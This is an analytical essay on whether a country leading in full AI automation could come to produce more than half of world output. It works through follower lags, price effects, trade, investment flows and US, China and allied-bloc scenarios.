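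Existing companies could slow such a plan. Davidson argued that the chip-equipment maker ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. ASML's most valuable knowledge is in its employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection, and its equipment took its suppliers many years to produce. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers enough to build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson still expected a delay of many months, which would use up most or all of a six-month lead.

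How quickly followers catch up depends on their computing capacity as well as on timing. Kokotajlo suggested that even Israel might outgrow the world if it got far enough ahead in AI. But he withdrew a version of the example in which Israel had only 5% of the world's computing capacity, because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up quickly. A lead in software is therefore less secure against China or the United States than against a small country.

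### What a leader could do to slow copying

A leader that wanted a longer lag would have to restrict most of the ways its companies now make money. It would have to keep its research secret, since even an announcement can help rivals. For example, Davidson thinks OpenAI made it much easier to build models like o1, which reasons at length before it answers, by publishing a graph of how o1's performance rose with the computing power it used.

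The leader would also have to limit foreign access to its AI, because customers can train their own models on the answers they receive. It would need strong protection against spies and hackers. Davidson considers it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining even one phone, chip or robot to take apart.

These restrictions would reduce the leader's output as well as its sales. Suppose that full automation adds 16 percentage points to the leader's growth and that followers copy it after five years. A leader that starts with 26% of world output would then see its share level off at 44%. If restrictions doubled the lag to 10 years but cut the boost to 12 points while they lasted, the leader's share would reach 54%, but its output after 10 years would be a third lower than without the restrictions.

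In this example, the leader can give up at most 5.5 of the 16 points and still reach half. The restrictions fail completely if followers can get similar technology elsewhere. Davidson warns that an American ban on foreign sales could send customers to Chinese AI companies, which would reduce American revenue without lengthening the American lead.

Competition between companies at home makes export restrictions harder to maintain. If five companies sell similar AI and four of them stop exporting it, foreign customers can buy from the fifth. The four lose revenue, and the followers' lag hardly changes. Each company therefore has a reason to keep selling even if all five would prefer a longer national lead. Only the government can stop them, and it would have to restrict exports of robots, medicines and software as well as AI.

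Davidson doubts that the United States would make this effort in ordinary circumstances, because it would make Americans poorer and shut out friendly democracies. He thinks it might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely, but it would make a bloc dominant rather than a single country.

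### Plausible ranges

No past technology resembles full automation closely enough to establish how many years followers would lag behind the leader. The ranges below are judgments based on the evidence above, and they apply to a leader whose economy grows by at most tens of percent a year. Each catch-up speed is the one that would keep followers the listed number of years behind in the Nelson–Phelps model when the leader grows at 2% a year.

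| Follower | Lag | Catch-up speed |
|---|---|---|
| China or the United States, whichever is behind | 1–5 years | 20–100% a year |
| Other rich economies | 2–8 years | 12–50% a year |
| Poor countries | 10–30 years | 2–9% a year |

China and the United States each have capable AI companies and a large industrial base, so they would have the shortest lags as followers. A one-year lag is longer than the present gap between their models and allows some time for building. A five-year lag would be plausible if chip controls held or if the leader secured most of the world's supply of robot parts.

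Other rich economies could rent AI instead of developing it, and they face few local obstacles to using it. The low end of their range applies if these economies can also buy the leader's machines. The high end matches the gap between early and late adopters of the internet, and would apply if the leader kept its best AI and robots at home.

For poor countries, the range starts at Latham-Proença's central estimate and extends past the 20 to 26 years that solar and wind power took to spread. Some might never receive the full boost. Middle-income countries such as Brazil and India would probably fall between the poor and the rich.

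A leader starting at 26% with a 16-point boost needs a 6.5-year lag. That is above the ranges for both China and the United States, near the top of the range for other rich economies, and well below the range for poor countries.

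## How trade, prices and investment change the result

Even if followers copied none of the leader's technology, trade and investment would change how quickly the leader's share of world output rose. The leader's goods get cheaper as it makes more of them, which holds down the value of its output. Some of the new factories may be in other countries, and what they produce would count toward those countries' output. If investments earn more in the leader's economy than elsewhere, investors will move their money there, which speeds up the leader's growth and slows everyone else's.

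### Why fast growth lowers a country's prices

In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) tried to explain why the gaps between rich and poor countries had stayed roughly stable since 1960, although some countries invest far more than others. In their basic model, as in a fully automated economy, production needs only capital, and each extra machine adds as much output as the last. Without trade, a country that saved more would grow faster forever, and its share of world output would approach 100%.

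Trade prevents this in the model. Each country makes its own products, and foreign products are imperfect substitutes for them. A country that accumulates capital faster than average has to sell more and more of the same products, so their price falls relative to the price of its imports, a ratio economists call the terms of trade. The return on its capital then falls, and it invests less. Meanwhile, its demand for imports raises the return on capital abroad. Eventually all countries grow at the same rate, though the high saver remains richer than the others.

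The slowdown in investment takes a long time. With the paper's baseline numbers, a country closes about 1.1% of the distance to its long-run position each year, so it needs about 60 years to get halfway. Even if the world economy grew 18% a year instead of 2%, the country would close only about 3% a year by the same formula and need 23 years to get halfway. A leading country could pass half of world output well before then.

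The slowdown also requires the leader to use imports to build new capital. If a country makes robots entirely from its own parts, a fall in their price reduces what a robot costs as well as what it earns, so building more robots stays just as profitable.

### Converting volume into value

Lower prices also have an immediate effect on the leader's share. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between the leader's goods and the followers' goods. If the leader's relative price falls by 1%, buyers increase their relative purchases of its goods by σ%. To sell 1% more, the leader therefore has to accept a price about 1/σ% lower, which gives a simple rule:

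growth differential by value = (1 − 1/σ) × growth differential by volume

If σ is 2 and the leader's output quadruples relative to the followers', its relative price halves and the relative value of its output only doubles. The table applies this rule to a case where the volume of the leader's output grows 16 percentage points a year faster than the followers'. The last row, in which prices don't change, matches the earlier crossing times.

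| Elasticity (σ) | Differential by value, points a year | Years for the US to cross, from 26% | Years for China to cross, from 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 2 | 8 | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| 2.6 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Perfect substitutes | 16 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

If σ were below 1, the leader's share by value would fall as it produced more. Acemoglu and Ventura assume σ is above 1, so a country cannot make itself poorer by accumulating capital. In their model the rule covers the whole economy even if a country exports only 30% of its output, because a machine that earns less making exports also earns less making goods for the home market.

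Estimates of σ for individual industries mostly range from 2 to 10. For whole economies, Acemoglu and Ventura estimated it from 79 countries' growth and terms of trade between 1965 and 1985. They found no relationship between growth and terms of trade in the raw data. But a country might grow because it has better products, which would raise its prices, or because it makes more of the same ones, which would lower them. To isolate the second kind of growth, they looked at countries that grew fast because they had started poor for their levels of schooling and health. Among these, each extra percentage point of growth went with a 0.6-point worsening in the terms of trade, which implies a σ of about 2.6.

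This estimate is imprecise. Values from about 1.9 to 14 fall within its margin of error, and across that range the US economy would outgrow the rest of the world combined in 7 to 14 years. Acemoglu and Ventura call the evidence preliminary.

The price effect can also keep a country from passing half of the world economy when it otherwise would. With a 16-point boost that followers receive 10 years later, the American share levels off at 64% by volume but, if σ is 2, at 44% by value. The United States passes half by value only if σ is at least 2.9, slightly above the paper's estimate.

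### New products

A leader can avoid much of the fall in prices by making new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones. If its range of products grew as fast as its output, it would sell no more of each product than before, and its terms of trade would not worsen.

In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, this does not happen because starting to make a new product takes workers. Wages rise as a country gets richer, so the cost of adding products rises in step with income. Full automation would weaken that argument because machines could set up and run the new production lines. A leading country with a fully automated economy might therefore add products much faster than past economies did.

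If the range grows at a fraction v of the rate at which output grows, relative to the followers, the rule becomes

growth differential by value = (1 − (1 − v)/σ) × growth differential by volume

With σ at 2 and v at one half, a 16-point growth differential by volume is 12 points by value, and the US economy overtakes the rest of the world combined after 8.7 years instead of 13. The price effect is therefore strongest if automation mainly produces large quantities of familiar goods, and weakest if it keeps producing things that no other country can make.

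### Constant-price and current-price shares

A country can produce more than half of world output at constant prices and less than half at current prices. Suppose the leader makes 26 units and the followers make 74, and every unit sells for $1. The leader's output then rises eightfold while the followers' stays the same. At the old prices, the leader's output is worth $208 out of $282, or 74%. But if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the leader's and the followers' goods, is 2, the leader's goods sell for 35% as much as the followers' goods, and its share at current prices is 49.8%.

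As with PPP and market exchange rates, the constant-price share better measures what the leader can do with its own output, and the current-price share better measures what it can buy abroad. A thousand robots can build the same power station whether they sell for $50,000 each or $5,000, but exporting them at the lower price buys only a tenth as much imported copper. A leader can largely ignore the fall in its export prices only if it makes nearly everything it needs.

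The leader's share of world output at constant prices depends on which year's prices one uses. Suppose the leader makes 6 robots and 20 units of services, and the followers make 14 robots and 60 units of services, each priced at $1. The leader then increases its robot output twentyfold, and the price of robots falls by 90% everywhere. The leader has 65% of world output at the old prices but 34% at the new ones. PPP doesn't solve this problem, because a worldwide fall in the price of robots also reduces the leader's share at PPP.

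New products make the comparison harder still. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagined an economy that consumes only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles measured consumption, so with enough horses, measured consumption would exceed any modern American's, yet someone might prefer the American's goods to any number of horses. If the leading country sold a cure for ageing that no other country could make, the cure would have no earlier price, and the country's share of world GDP at constant prices would depend heavily on how statisticians estimated one.

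Human services could have the opposite effect on current prices while automation is only partial. If the leading country still relied on human barbers and nurses, the price of their work would rise as the country got richer, which would increase its share of world output at market exchange rates. This effect would mostly disappear under full automation.

### Production abroad

The leading country may deploy much of its technology abroad. In Forethought's essay, Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, even if American AI is far ahead, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. He imagines American AI showing German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there, so production would stay spread around the world even after robots replace the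 workers.

The split of GDP would then depend partly on the price of AI. Suppose a German factory produces $100 of value before it pays for AI that runs in the United States. If a monopolist charges $60 for the AI, $60 counts toward American GDP and $40 toward German GDP. If competition lowers the price to $10, the German share rises to $90. Davidson thinks a single American AI company might capture most of the gains, while competition between several might leave most of them to the German firms.

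Suppose production grows by the same proportion everywhere and the United States starts with 26% of it. American AI companies would have to collect 32% of the value of all production abroad in fees to raise the American share of world GDP to half. One company might be able to charge that much for a while, but several companies selling similar AI probably could not.

### Output and ownership

National income, unlike GDP, counts income by where its recipients live. It equals GDP plus the income residents receive from abroad, minus the income paid abroad.

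The difference between a country's GDP and its income matters more as machines take over work, because a larger share of income then goes to the owners of capital. Suppose the United States has 26% of world GDP and foreigners own nothing there. If capital earned a third of all income, roughly as it does today, Americans would have to own 97% of the capital in other countries to receive half of world income. If capital earned 90% of all income, they would have to own only 36%.

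Davidson asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital, but does not answer the question. Americans would need to own 36% of the capital outside the United States. If the world's capital is worth about $470 trillion, as estimated earlier, and is spread in proportion to output, that share would cost roughly $125 trillion, or about four years of current American GDP. If host governments taxed the profits at 30%, Americans would need to own 51%.

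Foreign ownership can also leave the leading country with a smaller share of world income than of world GDP. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy to 2100. In its baseline, where automation continues at its recent pace, foreigners own over half of the capital in the United States by the end of the century. The United States has 14.4% of world GDP but 13.6% of world national income. China, which lends heavily abroad, has 14.9% of GDP and 15.6% of national income.

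National income better measures what a country's people can afford to buy or invest, while GDP better indicates what its government can tax, regulate or seize. If the United States and Germany stopped trading, for example, an American-owned factory in Germany would still be there, but its owners might never receive another payment from it.

### Capital that leaves for the leader

If machines are more profitable in the leader's economy, people elsewhere have a reason to invest there instead of at home. They can't move existing roads and buildings, but they can ship new machines and materials to the leader in exchange for shares or bonds.

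If followers invest 5% of their output in the leader's economy when the leader produces 26% of world output, the leader's investment rises by 14% of its output. If each dollar of new capital adds 50 cents a year to the leader's output, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the leader's growth rises by about seven percentage points. The followers' growth falls by only about 0.4 points, because without full automation an extra dollar of capital adds only about eight cents a year to their output. Together, these changes shorten the time the United States takes to outgrow the rest of the world combined from 6.5 years to about five.

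The gain from the followers' investment shrinks as the leader gets larger. Once the leader produces half of world output, an investment of 5% of the followers' output adds only 2.5 percentage points to its growth. The followers would also own part of the leader's new capital, so the leader's share of the world's national income would rise more slowly than its share of world GDP.

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) studies these investment flows with a model of 17 regions that cover 99% of the world's people. Companies in the model choose each year between older production methods and newer ones that use more capital and less labour. In the main scenario, automation advances ten times as fast as it has recently, and capital's share of American income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. US GDP in 2050 is 71% higher than it would be if automation continued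 at its recent pace, while world GDP is almost the same in both cases.

World output hardly rises at first because capital is scarce. Companies want to invest more, but people who expect to be richer later save less now, so interest rates rise. Regions with high wages and cheap capital adopt the new methods first, while China, where labour is cheaper, does not adopt them until 2046. Investment flows therefore also lengthen the followers' lag, even though the new methods are not secret.

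If world GDP stays the same and American GDP rises by 71%, the American share also rises by 71%. A PPP share of 14.6% would become 25%, and a market-rate share of 26% would become 44%. In the market-rate case, output in the rest of the world would be 25% lower than otherwise. If the rest of the world lost nothing, the American share would reach only 38%, so losses elsewhere account for more than a third of the increase.

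The 2026 update by Benzell and colleagues uses newer population forecasts. Automation at ten times the normal pace now gives the United States 26.7% of world GDP in 2050 instead of 14.3%, while world GDP is only 2% higher. The accumulated differential is 0.78, and the United States would need 1.79 to reach half of world GDP. The US share then falls to 25.3% by 2100, as more of the world adopts the new methods and accumulates capital.

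Neither simulation covers full automation, since workers still earn 40% of American income. But they show that a country can greatly increase its share of the world economy while the world as a whole gains very little. Both treat all output as a single good, so the prices of American exports can't fall. If they could fall, with a σ of 2.6, the same rise in volume would bring the American share in 2050 to about 21% by value.

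### Which followers lose and which gain

Poor countries could lose the most from these flows. Compared with automation at the normal pace, fast automation in the 2026 simulation reduces GDP in 2050 by 17% in China and 20% in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2100, China's GDP is 39% higher than it would have been. Sub-Saharan Africa does not adopt the new methods this century, and its GDP in 2100 is 23% lower.

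In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) also find that capital flows "uphill" to rich countries, which temporarily reduces GDP in developing ones. If robots replace only unskilled workers, countries with many such workers could lose permanently, because the goods those workers make would sell for less. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy over the past half century. They argue that the new technologies tend to need less labour and fewer natural resources, which many of these countries sell, and to concentrate profits in a few firms.

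Cheaper imports would offset part of the loss. But Latham-Proença, on the blog ChatGDP, points out that people with low incomes could still afford few of the new goods, however much prices fell. Cheaper imports would raise a poor country's share of world output only if it used them to produce more.

Exporters of minerals and energy could do much better, at least while the leader needs more than it can produce at home. Terms of trade improved for the oil exporters in Acemoglu and Ventura's data between 1965 and 1985, a period with two large rises in the oil price. An IMF (2026) article reports that demand for AI is already bringing exports and foreign investment to many emerging markets, particularly in energy and components. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (2026), a working paper, finds that a country's gains depend on its position in trade and production networks.

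Payments for imported materials slow the leader's rise because they count towards the suppliers' GDP, not the leader's. Suppose the US economy were growing 16 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. An increase in these payments equal to 5% of US production would delay the point at which the US overtook the rest of the world by about eight months. An increase equal to 10% would delay it by 1.4 years, and 25% by 4.3 years. At 50%, the US would never overtake the rest of the world, however much it produced. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so a long delay would require a severe shortage of something the leader could neither replace nor mine at home.

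## Working the whole calculation for the United States and China

Suppose full automation adds 16 percentage points to American growth, China gets the same boost a year later, and all other countries get it ten years later. The United States would go from 26% of world output to almost exactly half. If China automated first and the United States followed a year later, China would end up with about a third.

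### The steps

These results come from the fixed-lag rule, with a separate lag for each group of followers:

1. Choose a measure and write down every group's starting share. At market exchange rates, the United States has 26%, China 17% and everyone else 57%.
2. Choose the boost, B, that automation adds to growth. Growth of 18% instead of 2% makes B 0.16.
3. Choose a lag, D, in years for each group of followers.
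4. Multiply each follower's starting share by e^(−B·D), and leave the leader's share as it is.
5. Divide the leader's share by the new total.

Step 4 works because every country eventually gets the same boost, so a follower permanently loses only the extra growth it missed while waiting. A one-year wait leaves it with 85% of the output it would have had without the lag, and a ten-year wait leaves it with 20%.

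| | Starting share | Lag | Multiply by | Result | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US leads** | | | | | |
| United States | 26% | 0 | 1 | 26.0 | 50.0% |
| China | 17% | 1 year | 0.852 | 14.5 | 27.9% |
| Everyone else | 57% | 10 years | 0.202 | 11.5 | 22.1% |
| **China leads** | | | | | |
| China | 17% | 0 | 1 | 17.0 | 33.6% |
| United States | 26% | 1 year | 0.852 | 22.2 | 43.7% |
| Everyone else | 57% | 10 years | 0.202 | 11.5 | 22.7% |

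If each boost arrived all at once, the United States would reach half of world output after ten years. With a 15-year transition, it would get there around year 25, when the slowest followers finish automating. Its majority would be so small that almost any change to the inputs could eliminate it.

### One fast rival and many slow followers

After step 4, China has more weight in the calculation than the 57% of the world economy that lags ten years. If China lagged ten years too, the United States would end with 64% of the world economy instead of 50%. If every other country lagged only one year, the United States would end with 29%, hardly more than it started with.

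A fast rival also limits how much the leader can gain from delays in other countries. With the United States one year behind, China could not get above 43% of world output, even if the other countries never automated. China would need a lead of 2.7 years to become larger than the United States. It would need a lead of 9.7 years over the United States to pass half of world output with the other countries ten years behind.

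China needs a much longer lead than the United States does because its rival starts out larger. The United States can pass half of world output with China close behind, as long as everyone else is slow, but China has to leave the United States far behind as well.

### Adding prices

Multiplying the boost, B, by (1 − 1/σ) before step 4 adjusts for the fall in the leader's prices. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2, a boost of 16 points becomes 8.

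The United States reaches 44% by value if every other country lags it by ten years, but 39% if China lags by only one year. China reaches 26% if it leads and the United States is a year behind. These figures assume that the United States, China and the rest of the world each make different goods.

### A bloc and a manufacturing leader

In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Rush Doshi proposes that the United States pool its strength with the European Union, India, Japan and seven other partners, a strategy he calls "allied scale". A Stanford FSI article on one of his talks, *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, puts the combined output of the United States and its key partners at three times China's at market exchange rates. With China at 17% of world output, the bloc's share is 51%.

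China starts with 30% of world manufacturing. Doshi puts China's manufacturing capacity at twice America's, so the United States starts with 15% and everyone else with 55%. In the table, the "close rival" is China when the United States or the bloc leads, and the United States when China leads.

| Leader and starting share | All lag 10 years | Close rival lags 1 year, others 10 | All lag 1 year | All lag 10 years, by value (σ = 2) | Close rival lags 1 year, others 10, by value (σ = 2) |
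|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 26% | 64% | 50% | 29% | 44% | 39% |
| China, 17% | 50% | 34% | 19% | 31% | 26% |
| US-led bloc, 51% | 84% | 71% | 55% | 70% | 63% |
| China, manufacturing, 30% | 68% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 44% |

The bloc keeps its majority in every case because any lag adds to it. Even if China automated first and the whole bloc followed a year later, the bloc would end with 65% of world output and China with 25%.

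These results depend on the members automating at the same time. If America's partners got the boost two years after the United States, the bloc would end with 68% instead of 71%, and the United States alone would have 40%. The members would also have to remain allies. Doshi acknowledges that American tariffs and threats have strained the alliances, and the Stanford article calls the coalition's advantage "entirely theoretical".

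At PPP, the members of Doshi's coalition have a combined share of about 48%, based on figures from Sanyal and colleagues and the IMF. If China were one year behind and the other countries ten years behind, the coalition would end with 67%. India accounts for more than eight percentage points of the starting share, so the coalition would start near half only if India joined.

China's case is much stronger in manufacturing, but it depends on how quickly America's partners follow. The Stanford article puts the coalition's share of world manufacturing at one and a half times China's, or 45% if China has 30%. If the whole coalition lagged China by one year, China would end with 41% of manufacturing instead of 56%. Germany, Japan and South Korea would matter as much as the United States.

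### Splitting the followers further

The other 57% of the world economy includes rich countries that would probably automate long before poor ones. Suppose these rich countries have 25% of world output and the rest have 32%. The table uses the ranges of lags estimated earlier.

| Lags in years (rival, other rich, poor) | US share if it leads | China's share if it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 1, 2, 10 | 40% | 27% |
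| Middle: 3, 5, 20 | 53% | 37% |
| Long: 5, 8, 30 | 64% | 47% |

In the middle case, the United States passes half of world output about 21 years after automation begins, if the transition takes 15 years. China stays below half in all three cases.

Prices could reverse the result for the United States. With σ at 2, the US share by value would be 42% in the middle case and 49% in the long case.

### Which inputs matter most

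The next table starts from the example in which the close rival lags by one year and everyone else by ten, then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | US share if it leads | China's share if it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth boost | 5.7 to 67 points | 35–75% | 23–56% |
| Lag of everyone except the close rival | 5 to 20 years | 39–61% | 26–41% |
| Measure of output | Market rates or PPP | 33–50% | 34–43% |
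| Price effect | σ of 2, or no price change | 39–50% | 26–34% |
| Close rival's lag | 1 to 5 years | 50–58% | 34–42% |
| Ordinary growth | Equal, or IMF rates for 25 years | 43–50% | 34–41% |
| Length of the transition | 5 to 30 years | No change | No change |

The boost comes first because estimates of it differ widely. The low estimate is for an economy that automates half of the remaining human tasks, and the high one is for an economy that doubles every year. In the formula itself, doubling the boost has the same effect as doubling every lag.

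China's lag ranks low because its plausible range is narrow. But each extra year of it adds 2.1 percentage points to the American share, more than the 1.7 points added by an extra year of lag for all the other followers.

Ordinary growth is the growth each economy would have without automation. For 2031, the IMF projects 1.8% in the United States, 3.3% in China and 2.4% for the world at market exchange rates, which implies about 2.4% in the remaining countries. If these differences lasted 25 years on top of the boost, the United States would lose seven points and China would gain about as many. The differences might not last that long, because ageing and schooling would matter less once machines did the work.

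The length of the transition affects only the date, as long as the lags stay the same. It matters much more in Latham-Proença's sensitivity test, where it ranks second after the growth rate under full automation. He measures how much welfare poor countries lose from delay within a fixed 25 years, so a faster transition leaves them behind for more of those years.

### The lag at which the answer flips

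The table shows the minimum lag between each leader and its followers that would let the leader pass half of world output, at three speeds of growth. It assumes that followers grow by 2% a year until they get the boost. In the first two rows, all followers have the same lag. The last two rows show how far behind the close rival must be if everyone else is ten years behind.

| Leader | Output doubles every 4 years | Every year | Every month |
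|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all followers alike | 6.8 years | 19 months | 6.6 weeks |
| China, all followers alike | 10.3 years | 28 months | 10 weeks |
| United States, with China as the close rival | 1.4 years | No lag needed | No lag needed |
| China, with the United States as the close rival | 11.2 years | 8 months | 19 days |

If output doubles every year or every month, a ten-year lag makes the other followers' output negligible. The United States then needs no lead over China because it starts out larger. The ten years can't be taken literally in the monthly column, because 120 doublings would exhaust any planet's resources. The lag there just means that the others start too late to affect the result.

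A leader might pass through more than one of these speeds. Damon Binder's article for AI Frontiers estimates that after AI could do all human work, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. The automated economy would approach yearly doubling only later. Binder notes that at that rate, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A two-year lead over every other country would then raise the United States to 58% of world output, but China to only 45%.

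Consumption would lengthen the required lags. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, the United States would need a lag of 32 months and China one of four years. Better production methods could shorten the lags. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* argues that factories designed for robots instead of people could grow faster than today's methods allow.

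Whether faster growth helps the leader depends on whether copying speeds up too, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, the answer is nearly the same across the columns. If copying stays at human speed, a one-year lag is far too short for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world when its economy doubles every four years, but far more than enough when it doubles every month.

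A country that narrowly misses half could also do worse than the fixed-lag rule implies. In the comments on Forethought's essay, Davidson considered a company that still has less physical capital than the rest of the world when others get equally good AI. In the next doubling, the others build more machines, learn more from building them, and so improve them faster. By the same reasoning, a leading country that stops at 48% would see its share start to fall if production experience drives progress, whereas under the fixed-lag rule it would keep its 48%.

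### Common mistakes

**One mistake is to treat the rest of the world's output as fixed.** In Forethought's eightfold example, American output grows from 1 to 8 while everyone else's stays at 3. If the rest of the world's output doubled over the same period, the ratio would be 8 to 6 and the American share 57%. If it tripled, the American share would be 47%. The mistake matters less over a few months of ordinary growth, because the rest of the world's output hardly changes. A calculation that makes this mistake uses the same number for the rest of the world's output at the beginning and the end.

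It is a mistake to project a growth differential past the point where other countries begin copying the leader. If the United States outgrew everyone else by 16 points a year for 25 years, it would have 95% of world output. But if the others get the same boost after ten years, the differential disappears and the US share stops rising at 64%. A projection has this problem if its accumulated differential exceeds the boost multiplied by the longest lag. Here the differential accumulates to 4.0 over 25 years, but the ten-year lag limits it to 1.6.

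A growth differential can also end without any copying. According to Rhodium Group's *China's Moment of Weakness*, China's share of world GDP peaked at 18.5% in 2021 and has fallen since, as a property collapse and weak domestic demand slowed its economy. A projection made in 2021 by extending China's earlier rise would not have predicted this decline.

It is a mistake to use the lag between AI models for the whole economy. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Giving every follower a seven-month lag would leave the United States with only 28% of world output, but that assumes robots and power stations spread as fast as software. A lag that comes from test scores and is measured in months is a sign of this mistake.

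Even the lag between models depends on how it is measured. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a US government evaluation that put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A review on the blog thezvi, *On Kimi K3*, still put it four to six months behind overall, and added that "the months are denser now". If progress has sped up, a shorter lag can mean an equally large gap in capability.

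As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published gaps also usually measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level may differ, because it depends on the follower's chips, talent and future progress. The fixed-lag rule assumes that both gaps are the same length.

**Counting the same spillover twice understates the leader's share.** Suppose someone shortens the lag from ten years to five because the leader sells its robots abroad, then adds two percentage points a year to followers' growth for ten years because they import robots. The American share would fall from 44% to 39%, although both changes describe the same sales. Counting an obstacle twice has the opposite effect. Latham-Proença's ten-year lag already includes a few years for poor countries' lighter use of new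 technology, so cutting their boost for the same reason would exaggerate the leader's gains.

Setting every lag to zero reveals both errors. All countries then automate together, so the leader's share should stay where it started if ordinary growth is equal. In the robot example, the American share falls from 26% to 22%. If followers got a boost of 12 points instead of 16, the American share would rise to 49% after 25 years. Giving followers a smaller boost is justified only if it represents a lasting difference that the lag does not already include.
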